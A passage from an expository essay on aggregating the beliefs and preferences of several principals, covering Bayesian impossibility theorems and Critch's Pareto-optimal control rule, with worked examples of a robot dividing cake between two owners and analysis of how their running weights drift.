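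*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, working paper 1993, final version 1995) does not require the group to form its beliefs and values separately. It takes the preferences of a single group's members as given and uses a theory by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which people rank *prospects* instead of lotteries. A prospect, such as "Alice gets the cake if it is red, and Bob gets it if it is green", specifies only what happens in each possible state of the world. Savage showed that anyone whose ranking satisfies certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with probabilities of their own.

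Mongin assumed that the members' preferences and the group's own preferences all satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences. The result depends on which Pareto condition expresses this respect. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the results for two people whose beliefs differ and whose tastes are neither the same nor exactly opposed. It uses a simpler version of Savage's framework, in which outcomes may themselves be lotteries.

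| Condition on the group | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | The group copies one member's ranking or exactly reverses it |
| Semistrong Pareto | The group copies one member's ranking |
| Strong Pareto | Nothing |

Making Alice a dictator violates Strong Pareto, which requires the group to side with Bob whenever Alice is indifferent. For example, Alice values an even split of the cake at 20, the same as a lottery that gives her the whole cake with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise gives it to Bob. Bob expects 20 from the split but only 10 from the lottery. Strong Pareto therefore requires the robot to prefer the split, but a robot that copied Alice's ranking would be indifferent.

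Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, sketch a proof that we can apply to the cake. Suppose the robot ranks policies by a single probability $p$ of red and a single utility function $V$. As in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference implies that its score for any policy is a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, apart from a constant. For a policy that leads to outcome $x$ if the cake is red and $y$ if it is green,

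$$pV(x) + (1-p)V(y) = w^1[\,0.9\,U^1(x) + 0.1\,U^1(y)\,] + w^2[\,0.1\,U^2(x) + 0.9\,U^2(y)\,].$$

If we change only $x$, the equation shows that $V$ must weight Alice's utility and Bob's in the ratio $0.9w^1 : 0.1w^2$. If we change only $y$, the ratio must be $0.1w^1 : 0.9w^2$. With equal weights, these ratios are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. No function $V$ can satisfy both ratios unless $w^1$ or $w^2$ is zero, in which case one owner is a dictator.

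The contradiction disappears if Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, because their probabilities then factor out of the right side and leave Harsanyi's weighted sum. It also disappears if they have the same utility function, which then factors out and lets the robot use a weighted average of their probabilities. In the laundry example, Alice and Bob disagreed about the rain but assigned the same utilities to the laundry. With equal weights, the robot could put the chance of rain at 35%, halfway between their estimates, and would choose the policy that both liked best.

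Larger groups can have more exceptions, when some members' beliefs or tastes are combinations of other members'. But these exceptions help little in designing a robot for owners who may differ in any way. Mongin and Pivato consider this restriction on diversity neither realistic nor justified.

A different theory of choice under uncertainty would not remove the problem. In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) considered a broad class of preferences, including those of people who use a range of probabilities because they cannot settle on one. He proved that when members' tastes are varied enough, a group with preferences in this class can satisfy Strong Pareto only if everyone maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs.

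### Why Pareto-optimal policies still exist

These theorems show that a group cannot both respect all its members' unanimous preferences and rank every policy by one belief and one utility function for outcomes. They don't rule out Pareto-optimal policies for Alice and Bob, such as the bet, because a Pareto-optimal policy need not come from that kind of ranking.

*Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) traces the conflict to *statewise dominance*, the principle that if one option leads to a better outcome than another in every possible state, the group should prefer it. With equally weighted utilities, the even split scores 20 and the bet scores 15, whether the cake is red or green. By statewise dominance, the robot should therefore split the cake. But both owners prefer the bet, so the Pareto condition requires the robot to choose the bet.

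In one of their examples, a father can pay for three years of university for each of his two children, or for eight years for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child believes they have only a one-in-three chance of doing better, so each expects about 2.7 years from the contest and prefers the more equal option, a certain three years. But the contest provides eight years in total whoever wins, compared with six under the equal plan. If the father cares only about the total, the contest is better by statewise dominance, although both children oppose it.

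Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise that requires the group to prefer an option only when both principles favour it. The group's ranking is then a mixture of the members' expected utilities and a separate expected utility for the group. Unless the members share essentially the same beliefs, fully following either principle means giving up the other.

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference aggregation under uncertainty*, argue that Strong Pareto conflicts with each of two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4. P3 requires a group to rank outcomes the same way in every state of the world. A robot that carries out the bet violates P3 because it prefers giving the cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green. P4 requires that the group's preference for betting on one event over another not depend on the prize. If the robot could promise an extra slice on the condition that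 the cake was a particular colour, it would choose red when the slice was for Alice, who expects red, and green when it was for Bob. Anyone inferring from these choices which colour the robot thought more likely would get two different answers.

A group can always satisfy the Pareto conditions if the value it places on an outcome may depend on the state. Mongin shows that it can then simply add up the members' expected utilities, with a positive weight on each. He considered this mathematically trivial and unsatisfactory, because the group's preferences no longer determine definite probabilities. When he also required definite probabilities, a more limited form of the impossibility returned.

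This is a real drawback for a government that wants to defend a single forecast in public. It matters much less for Alice and Bob, because each already has an opinion about the cake and the robot can serve them without having its own. The geometric argument for the weights also doesn't need shared beliefs, so every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, calculated before the robot observes anything.

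Other economists have kept a single group belief and weakened the Pareto condition. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe a 2004 theorem by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler. It requires a group to respect unanimous preferences only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. A group that meets this weaker condition maximises a weighted sum of utilities, using a weighted average of its members' beliefs. A robot built this way is a pooling robot, and with equal weights on the owners' utilities it would split the cake even though both owners asked for the bet. That may suit a planner who thinks agreement based on conflicting beliefs deserves no respect, but it gives Alice and Bob a reason to buy a different robot.

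## The rule a Pareto-optimal agent must follow

To carry out the bet on the cake, a robot must favour Alice after seeing red and Bob after seeing green. Critch derived a formula for these shifts in priority and proved that Pareto-optimal policies follow it, whatever the principals believe or want. He told Filan that the mathematics was "just linear algebra" and that the only special thing about it was "bothering to think about it". He guessed that nobody had found the result before 2017 because few people had studied sequential decisions and disagreement together.

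### Starting weights for whole policies

The geometric argument for Harsanyi's weights still works when each owner calculates expected utility from their own beliefs. So for every Pareto-optimal policy there are starting weights, $w^1$ for Alice and $w^2$ for Bob, neither of them negative and together equal to one, such that the policy maximises the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} w^j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi].$$

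For the cake, we can work out the best policy for every pair of starting weights:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice's and Bob's expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 (about 0.05) | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0, 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 (about 0.18) | Split | All to Bob | 18, 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 (about 0.82) | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27, 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 (about 0.95) | All to Alice | Split | 29, 18 |
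| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30, 0 |

At each boundary, the two neighbouring policies tie. The other four policies, including the one that always splits the cake, are not best for any weights.

An engineer can compare whole policies when the problem is dividing one cake, but not when building a working robot. A robot that acts ten times, each time after one of two possible observations and with three actions to choose from, has $3^{2046}$ policies that involve no chance, a number with nearly a thousand digits. The engineer therefore needs a rule for choosing one action at a time.

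### A single problem with a hidden coin

The standard methods for solving a POMDP need one set of probabilities and one utility function, but the weighted sum contains two of each. Critch solved this by imagining a coin toss that selects Alice with probability $w^1$ and Bob with probability $w^2$. The world then works as the selected person believes, and the robot's utility is that person's. The toss happens once, before anything else, and the robot never sees the result, which Critch called $B$.

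Critch called the combined problem a *POMDP mixture* and wrote it $D = w^1D^1 + w^2D^2$. Each of its states is a pair $(j, s)$, where $j$ is the result of the toss and $s$ is a state from principal $j$'s own POMDP. The first state is $(j, s_1)$ with probability $w^j \times T^j(s_1)$. After that, $j$ stays fixed and $s$ changes as principal $j$ expects. Observations follow $\Omega^j$, and the utility of a run is $U^j$.

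With equal starting weights, the mixture for the cake has four cases:

| Coin picks | Colour | Probability | Utility that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Red | 0.45 | Alice's |
| Alice | Green | 0.05 | Alice's |
| Bob | Red | 0.05 | Bob's |
| Bob | Green | 0.45 | Bob's |

The bet earns 30 in the first and last cases and nothing in the other two, so its expected utility in the mixture is 0.9 × 30 = 27. That is also the equally weighted sum of the 27 Alice expects and the 27 Bob expects. The two numbers agree for every policy and every pair of weights, because averaging over the coin gives

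$$\mathbb{E}^D[U;\pi] = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w^j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi].$$

Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore optimal for some mixture, so an engineer can look for one using methods designed for a single owner.

Desai and colleagues describe the mixture as a generalised version of a construction from Bayesian reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with probabilities for several models of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a recent form in which chance draws one decision problem from a family and keeps it fixed, and the agent treats the unknown draw as part of the hidden state. He identifies this with a device that Harsanyi introduced in 1967 for games whose players don't know one another's preferences. The initial probabilities in those settings describe real uncertainty, whereas Alice and Bob's starting weights are terms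 of a deal, and neither of them believes that a random draw took place.

Both 2017 papers contain a slip in the formal definition. They print the probability of an observation in state $(j, s)$ as $\mathbb{P}(B=j) \times \Omega^j(o \mid s)$, but the first factor should not be there. The probability of the first state already includes the probability of the coin's result, and the printed formula would count it again at every step. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything the robot might see and have starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A program using the printed formula would raise Alice's weight to about 99% after ten observations, even though neither owner had predicted better than the other. The proof doesn't use the extra factor, and Desai and colleagues define the mixture without it.

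### Choosing after one history at a time

There is now only one decision problem, so Richard Bellman's *principle of optimality*, from the 1950s, applies. According to this principle, once part of an optimal plan has been carried out, the remaining plan is optimal for the rest of the problem.

This holds because a policy's expected utility is a sum over the possible histories at step $i$, where each term is the probability of a history times the expected utility given that history. What the robot does after a red cake affects only the red term, so it can choose the best action for red without considering what it would have done after green.

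The robot's later actions do affect the current term, so an engineer works backwards. She finds the best last action for every possible history, then the best second-to-last action given those last actions, and so on to the start. In symbols, a policy that satisfies the following condition after every history is optimal for the mixture:

$$\pi_i(\,\cdot \mid h_i) \in \underset{\alpha}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \Big(\mathbb{P}(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})) \times \mathbb{E}^D[U \mid h_i;\, a_i \sim \alpha;\, \pi_{>i}]\Big).$$

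Here $\alpha$ is a list of probabilities for the next action, and "argmax" means the set of lists with the highest score. The observations so far are $o_{\le i}$, the earlier actions are $a_{<i}$, and $\pi_{>i}$ is the rest of the policy. The first factor is the probability of those observations in the mixture, given those actions. It is the same for every $\alpha$, so it affects the choice only if it is zero.

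Critch and Russell point out that this condition, unlike Bellman's usual equation, holds for any utility function over whole sequences of states. The best action also doesn't depend on the earlier parts of the policy. Critch remarked in a footnote that this can explain why the sunk cost fallacy is a fallacy.

The robot rarely needs to randomise. As Garrido-Merchán notes for ordinary decision problems, expected utility is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so at least one action is always optimal on its own. Alice and Bob need a random choice only if they want a point between two corners of the attainable shape.

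### Updating the coin

After some observations, the robot can work out how likely it is that the coin picked Alice. By Bayes' rule,

$$\mathbb{P}(B=j \mid h_i) = \frac{w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}{w^1\,\mathbb{P}^1(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})) + w^2\,\mathbb{P}^2(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}.$$

These two probabilities are the *running weights*. The expected utility in the mixture, given the history, is the average of Alice's and Bob's conditional expected utilities with the running weights:

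$$\mathbb{E}^D[U \mid h_i; \dots] = \mathbb{P}(B=1 \mid h_i)\,\mathbb{E}^1[U^1 \mid h_i; \dots] + \mathbb{P}(B=2 \mid h_i)\,\mathbb{E}^2[U^2 \mid h_i; \dots].$$

In Bellman's condition, the factor in front of this expectation is $\mathbb{P}(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$, which equals the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel and leave the rule that Critch and Russell call the *Pareto-optimal control theorem*. After each history, the agent chooses

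$$\pi_i(\,\cdot \mid h_i) \in \underset{\alpha}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \Big( w^1\,\mathbb{P}^1(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\; \mathbb{E}^1[U^1 \mid h_i;\, a_i \sim \alpha;\, \pi_{>i}] \;+\; w^2\,\mathbb{P}^2(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\; \mathbb{E}^2[U^2 \mid h_i;\, a_i \sim \alpha;\, \pi_{>i}] \Big).$$

(Critch's first version of the proof leaves out the condition on $B$ in the expectations. Critch and Russell put it in, and the result is the same.)

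### How to read the rule

Each principal contributes a product of three numbers:

- $w^j$ is the starting weight, which the principals agree on when they build the agent.
- $\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$ is the probability that principal $j$'s original beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed, supposing that it took the actions it did take.
- $\mathbb{E}^j[U^j \mid h_i;\, a_i \sim \alpha;\, \pi_{>i}]$ is what principal $j$, after updating on the history, would expect if the agent drew its next action from $\alpha$ and then followed the rest of the policy.

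A Pareto-optimal agent must judge each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs and weight them by how well those beliefs have predicted the agent's observations.

The first instruction can look perverse because the robot must judge Alice's prospects by her own beliefs even when Bob has predicted the weather better. On a laundry day with dark clouds, Alice now thinks the chance of rain is 50%, while Bob, who has the better record, thinks it is 80%. The expected utility for Alice of hanging her clothes on the line is 5 by her beliefs and 2 by his. The robot must use 5. It accounts for Bob's better predictions by giving more weight to what he wants, never by correcting Alice's estimate.

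The second instruction does not change the deal. Alice's starting weight multiplies her expected utility from the whole policy, and for the cake that product is

$$w^1\,\mathbb{E}^1[U^1;\pi] = w^1 \times 0.9 \times \mathbb{E}^1[U^1 \mid \text{red};\pi] + w^1 \times 0.1 \times \mathbb{E}^1[U^1 \mid \text{green};\pi].$$

The factors 0.9 and 0.1 were part of Alice's expected utility from the beginning. Her weight is $w^1$ before the robot sees anything, and it stays $w^1$ in every later comparison of whole policies. Only the weight on her *conditional* expectation, the utility she expects given what the robot has seen, changes. The fixed-weight rule is wrong because it omits the 0.9 and the 0.1.

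The robot can update the running weights after each observation without keeping a full record of the past. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that this principal, having learned from the earlier observations, gave to the newest one, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a sensor that reports which of two rooms contains an object and is right 85% of the time. After two reports of "left", the probability that the object is in the left room is about 97%, and an agent can keep that number and discard the reports. An agent for two principals needs one such set of beliefs for each of them, plus the running weights. If utility also depends on past states, the beliefs must cover those too.

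### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the action is treated as set from outside, so it is not evidence about the causes that would normally produce it. The agent's past actions come after "do" because the principals' predictions depend on them. If Alice thinks the dryer shrinks jumpers and Bob doubts it, the robot can see who is right only after using the dryer, but its choice to use the dryer is not evidence for either view.

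*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains what goes wrong when an agent ignores this distinction. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. An agent that has learned to imitate the expert, but doesn't know where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it then treats its choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, even though the probability is still one half. When it applies Bayes' rule, the agent must leave out the probability that the expert would have picked that box and update only on what it sees when the box opens.

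In Critch's setting, the calculation for principal $j$ is

$$\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_i} T^j(s_1) \prod_{k=1}^{i} \Omega^j(o_k \mid s_k) \prod_{k=1}^{i-1} T^j(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

This is the probability of a run up to step $i$, summed over all the states the agent might have passed through, without the factors for the policy's choices. For a robot that follows a known policy, leaving out those factors doesn't change the running weights, because Alice and Bob agree on them and they would cancel.

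For a robot that learned by imitation, they could matter a great deal. Suppose its training examples came from a servant who knew the result of the coin toss between Alice and Bob and gave the cake to whoever won. The robot hands Alice a cake and concludes from this that she won the toss. From then on it serves only Alice, just because it served her once.

### The cake with equal starting weights

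Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5, and the cake is red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9, so the agent multiplies her conditional expected utility by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Bob gave red a probability of 0.1, so the agent multiplies his by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| Action | Score after red | Score after green |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 |
| Split | 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10 | 0.05 × 20 + 0.45 × 20 = 10 |
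| All to Bob | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 |

The robot gives the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, a bet that no fixed weight could reliably produce. The two winning scores add up to 27, the bet's weighted sum before anyone saw the cake. Rescaling the numbers after red to running weights of 0.9 and 0.1 changes the scores to 27, 20 and 3 but doesn't change the choice.

The rule also reproduces the other policies in the table of starting weights. After either colour, the robot gives everything to Alice if her running weight is above 2/3, splits the cake if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Bob if it is below 1/3. For example, the rule produces the policy in the table's second row when Alice starts with 0.1. After red, Alice and Bob both have 0.09, so their running weights are equal and the robot splits the cake. After green, Alice has 0.01 and Bob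 has 0.81, so Bob gets everything.

Alice's starting weight could be 0.2 or 0.8 without changing what the robot does. The forum post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* likewise says that small changes in running weights usually don't affect the best action, but that at certain tipping points the agent's behaviour changes completely. A principal's running weight may therefore fall for a long time before the principal loses anything.

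### Shared beliefs, shared values and more principals

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give every series of observations the same probability. That probability is then a common factor in the rule, and we can drop it as long as it isn't zero. This leaves the expected value of $w^1U^1 + w^2U^2$ given the history, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell obtain Harsanyi's weighted sum this way, as a special case of their theorem.

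The weights also stay fixed if Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything the robot can detect, even if they disagree about other things, because neither then ever predicts what the robot detects better than the other. Suppose Alice believes that the dryer slowly ruins elastic, Bob doesn't, and the robot's sensors cannot detect worn elastic. This disagreement doesn't change the weights, but the robot must still use Alice's opinion of the dryer for Alice's clothes and Bob's for Bob's. It therefore cannot replace the couple with a single imaginary owner who has one set of beliefs.

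When the owners share a utility function but not their beliefs, as they did on the first laundry day, the rule turns into ordinary learning. With equal starting weights, the running weights after dark clouds are 0.39 for Alice and 0.61 for Bob. The robot's overall probability of rain is therefore

$$0.39 \times 0.5 + 0.61 \times 0.8 \approx 0.68.$$

A robot that started with the couple's average forecast of 35% and updated it on the dark clouds would get the same number. If it instead kept the weights equal and averaged the updated forecasts, it would get 65%, which doesn't follow from the 35% by Bayes' rule.

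For $n$ principals, the coin becomes a die with $n$ sides, and the rule is

$$\pi_i(\,\cdot \mid h_i) \in \underset{\alpha}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\; \mathbb{E}^j[U^j \mid h_i;\, a_i \sim \alpha;\, \pi_{>i}].$$

Critch noted that one can also add the principals one at a time, in any order. This works because a mixture of two POMDPs is itself a POMDP, so it can be mixed with a third. For example, if Alice and Bob have equal weights in their mixture, and that mixture has weight 2/3 and Carol has weight 1/3, each of the three ends up with 1/3.

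Suppose Carol thinks that red and green are equally likely. After a red cake, the running weights are 0.60 for Alice, 0.07 for Bob and 0.33 for Carol. Carol's weight hasn't changed, because the probability she gave to red, 0.5, equals the average of the three principals' probabilities. A principal gains weight only when she gave the observation a higher probability than the group's weighted average.

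### Where the theorem needs care

The theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows the rule for some starting weights. When one starting weight is zero, the "if" part holds under the weaker test of Pareto-optimality in the papers from January 2017 and 2018, but it can fail under the stricter test in the November 2017 paper. For example, if Bob's weight is zero, the rule permits any policy that is best for Alice, even when another would be just as good for Alice and better for Bob.

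We can fix this by requiring both starting weights to be positive. Any policy that follows the rule is then Pareto-optimal in the strict sense. The requirement excludes no Pareto-optimal policies, because the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a polygon. Even the policy that always gives the cake to Alice is best for some positive weights, such as 0.96 for her and 0.04 for Bob.

The "only if" part is also slightly too strong. A Pareto-optimal policy must follow the rule only after histories that can occur under that policy, but all three papers state that it must do so after *every* history, including those that its own actions rule out. Suppose the robot could begin the day by locking the garden door but never does. Its policy may contain a foolish plan for what to do with the door locked, and this affects nobody's expected utility. An engineer can always replace such plans with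 ones that fit the rule, without making either owner worse off.

If the cake turns out to be blue and both owners had given that a probability of zero, every action scores zero and the robot may do anything. Critch and Russell keep the probability in their formula because of such cases, even though it usually makes no difference to an ordinary POMDP. If only Alice had ruled out blue, her running weight would fall to zero and stay there, and the robot would serve only Bob. The rule would still be Pareto-optimal, since Alice was certain beforehand that the cake would not be blue. Owners who don't trust their own certainty that far should give every possible observation at least a small probability.

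### The coin as a moral fact

Critch also considered treating the imaginary coin as real. The starting weights would then be the robot's initial beliefs about a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is right to pursue. Critch linked this reading to *moral realism*, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers. Desai and colleagues observe that, within the mixture, the robot's belief about $B$ is the same as its belief about which utility function is "correct".

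He thought it might describe the sense many people have that they can settle moral questions by observing the world. If someone's mind worked roughly like a Pareto-optimal agent for several outlooks, a shift towards one outlook's utility function might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

Still, he called the interpretation "a bit unnatural". The hidden fact is a fiction that links how the world works to whose utility function ought to be maximised. Either the world works as Alice believes and her utility function ought to be maximised, or it works as Bob believes and his ought to be. Neither owner has to believe this, and both may keep facts and values separate. With equal starting weights, seeing a red cake raises the probability that Alice's utility function is the right one from 50% to 90%, though the cake's colour has no bearing on who should eat it.

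But without this tie the policy would not be Pareto-optimal. Suppose an engineer replaces the coin with two independent ones, one to decide whose beliefs are true and the other to decide whose utility function is right. The robot now learns nothing about the second coin from seeing the colour. This is a more natural way to be uncertain about both facts and values, but the robot splits the cake, as it would if it pooled the owners' beliefs, even though both owners prefer the bet.

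## How fast and how far the weights move

Suppose Alice and Bob's robot divides a new cake every day. The running weights then keep moving, and before accepting the rule, each owner will want to know how quickly the other could gain control and whether a weight that has fallen can rise again.

### Log odds

It is easiest to follow the ratio of Alice's running weight to Bob's, known as the *odds*. Its natural logarithm, the *log odds*, turns the products in the rule into a sum. If $W^j_i$ is principal $j$'s running weight after observation $i$, then

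$$\ln\frac{W^1_i}{W^2_i} = \ln\frac{w^1}{w^2} + \sum_{k=1}^{i} \ln\frac{\mathbb{P}^1(o_k \mid o_{<k}, \mathrm{do}(a_{<k}))}{\mathbb{P}^2(o_k \mid o_{<k}, \mathrm{do}(a_{<k}))}.$$

The first term comes from the starting weights and never changes. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if Alice gave the observation a higher probability than Bob did. Log odds are measured here in *nats*, and adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Equal weights have log odds of 0, and odds of 99 to 1 have log odds of about 4.6.

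Suppose Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks 40%, and both treat the colours as independent from day to day. Each red cake adds ln 1.5, or 0.405 nats, to the log of the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, and each green one subtracts the same amount. With equal starting weights, the ratio depends only on how many more red cakes than green ones there have been. Once red leads by two, the odds are 2.25 to 1 and Alice's weight is above two-thirds, so the robot gives her the whole cake even though Bob's weight is still 0.31.

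### The average drift

Let $p(o)$ be the true probability of observation $o$. On average, one observation changes the log odds by

$$\sum_o p(o)\ln\frac{\mathbb{P}^1(o)}{\mathbb{P}^2(o)} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^2) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\mathbb{P}^1),$$

where

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_o p(o)\ln\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the forecast $q$ from the truth $p$. In words, it is the average amount by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the forecast probability. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. The log odds drift towards the principal whose forecasts have the smaller divergence.

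If Alice is right, her divergence is zero and the drift equals Bob's divergence. With beliefs of 60% and 40%, the drift is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081 nats per cake. The table shows how long the average drift takes to move the weights from equal to 99 to 1 in her favour.

| Alice's and Bob's probabilities for red | Drift if Alice is right (nats per cake) | Cakes until 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
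| 51% and 49% | 0.0008 | About 5,700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.081 | About 57 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.34 | About 14 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.76 | About 3 |

When the forecasts differ only slightly, the weights drift at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 2 percentage points moves them about a hundred times more slowly than a gap of 20.

Luck matters too, especially early on. With beliefs of 60% and 40%, if Alice is right, Bob still has about a 6% chance of being ahead after 57 cakes. But the total drift grows in proportion to the number of cakes, while the typical random swing grows only with the square root of that number, so Alice eventually pulls ahead for good.

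A larger starting weight gives a principal only a head start. If Bob negotiates a starting weight of 0.99 and Alice is right, the average drift cancels his advantage in the same 57 cakes.

### What each principal expects

Let $W$ be Alice's current weight, and let $p(o)$ and $q(o)$ now be Alice's and Bob's probabilities for an observation $o$. The mixture POMDP gives $o$ the probability $m(o) = Wp(o) + (1-W)q(o)$, and Alice's weight after observation $o$ is $W'(o) = Wp(o)/m(o)$.

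By the mixture's beliefs, the average new weight is

$$\sum_o m(o)\,W'(o) = W\sum_o p(o) = W.$$

So the mixture gives no reason to expect Alice's weight to rise or fall. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

Alice uses her own probabilities, which equal $W'(o)\,m(o)/W$. Her expectation is therefore

$$\sum_o p(o)\,W'(o) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_o m(o)\,W'(o)^2 = W + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_m(W')}{W}.$$

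The last term is the variance of the new weight under the mixture's beliefs, divided by the old weight. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the observation can't change the weights. So Alice expects her weight to rise whenever the two owners' forecasts differ.

With the original beliefs of 90% and 10%, her weight goes from 0.5 to 0.9 after red and to 0.1 after green. Under her own beliefs, she expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Bob, under his own beliefs, also expects a weight of 0.82 for himself. The two expectations add up to 1.64, although the weights always add up to 1.

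This is an instance of a known fact about Bayes' rule, that evidence on average raises the probability a Bayesian gives to the truth. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved it and showed that the logarithm of that probability also rises on average. They traced the logarithmic version to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, proved a stronger result. In this setting, it means that Alice considers every high value of her future weight more likely than the mixture does, and every low value less likely.

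The ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's behaves differently. Each observation multiplies it by $q(o)/p(o)$, and by Alice's beliefs the average of this factor is

$$\sum_{o:\,p(o)>0} p(o)\,\frac{q(o)}{p(o)} = \sum_{o:\,p(o)>0} q(o).$$

This equals 1 if Bob rules out everything that Alice rules out, and is less than 1 otherwise. In the first case, Alice expects the ratio to stay the same on average, even though she is sure it will approach zero in the long run. The average doesn't fall because, in very rare cases, the ratio becomes huge and Alice loses almost all her weight. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, for example, she gives ten green cakes in a row a probability of one in ten billion, but they would make the odds about 3.5 billion to 1 in Bob's favour, so that one possibility contributes 0.35 to an average of 1.

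The constant average also limits how likely Alice thinks it is that her weight will become very small. A positive quantity whose average never rises has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever reaching 99 times its starting value. So if Alice starts with a weight of 0.5, she believes the chance of its ever falling to 0.01 is at most about 1%, however long the robot runs. (A bound that Francetich and Kreps derive from the logarithm gives 15%.) Bob believes the same about his own weight.

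Giving Alice a higher weight never makes the robot do less for her, as she judges it. Both owners can therefore welcome the rule when they build the robot, because each expects to gain weight at the other's expense.

But a principal who expects her own weight to rise may still expect her combined weight with an ally to fall. Hart and Rinott give an example with three possible states, which we can read as three principals with weights of 1/3 each. Suppose Alice assigns a probability of 3/8 to the cake being red, Bob 3/4 and Carol 1/2. Carol expects her own weight to rise slightly, from 0.333 to 0.336. But she expects her combined weight with Bob to fall from 0.667 to 0.657, because she thinks he is overconfident about red. A country that joins a shared project with an ally could likewise expect its own weight to rise and their combined weight to fall.

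### When both are wrong

The weights can move even if both owners are wrong. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that when an agent considers only two models and a third is true, its beliefs concentrate on whichever of the two has the smaller divergence from the truth. In the mixture, the two models are the owners' outlooks, so the weight of the owner who is less wrong approaches 1.

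"Less wrong" here means having a smaller divergence from the true frequencies. Suppose 70% of cakes are red, Alice says 90% and Bob says 50%. Both are off by 20 percentage points, and Alice is right that most cakes are red, but her divergence is 0.154 nats and Bob's is 0.082. The log odds therefore move towards Bob by about 0.07 nats per cake, and the odds reach 99 to 1 in his favour after about 65 cakes. This happens because each green cake, to which Alice gave only 10%, lowers her weight much more than each red cake raises it. Her weight grows only if more than about 73% of cakes are red.

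If both are equally wrong, the weights still move, but with no drift towards either owner. Suppose Alice says 90%, Bob says 10%, and half of all cakes are red. After 100 cakes, there is about a 37% chance of a surplus of ten or more of one colour. A surplus of exactly ten makes the odds about 3.5 billion to 1. The robot would then serve one owner almost exclusively, although neither is the better forecaster in the long run. The other owner would eventually take the lead, but perhaps only after a very long time.

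### When beliefs merge

So far, neither Alice nor Bob has changed their forecast from day to day. If they learn from the cakes, their disagreement may shrink before either has lost all their weight.

Suppose Alice gives the first cake a 2/3 chance of being red and Bob gives it 1/3. After $r$ red cakes and $g$ green ones, with $n = r + g$, Alice puts the chance of red at $(r+2)/(n+3)$ and Bob puts it at $(r+1)/(n+3)$. They differ by only $1/(n+3)$, which soon becomes negligible. With equal starting weights, the likelihood ratios multiply to give

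$$\frac{W^1_n}{W^2_n} = \frac{r+1}{g+1}.$$

After 60 red cakes and 40 green ones, Alice's weight is 61/102, or about 0.60. If 60% of cakes are red in the long run, her weight settles at 0.60. The owners then make the same forecast, and the robot maximises a sum with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But those weights depend partly on what the robot has seen.

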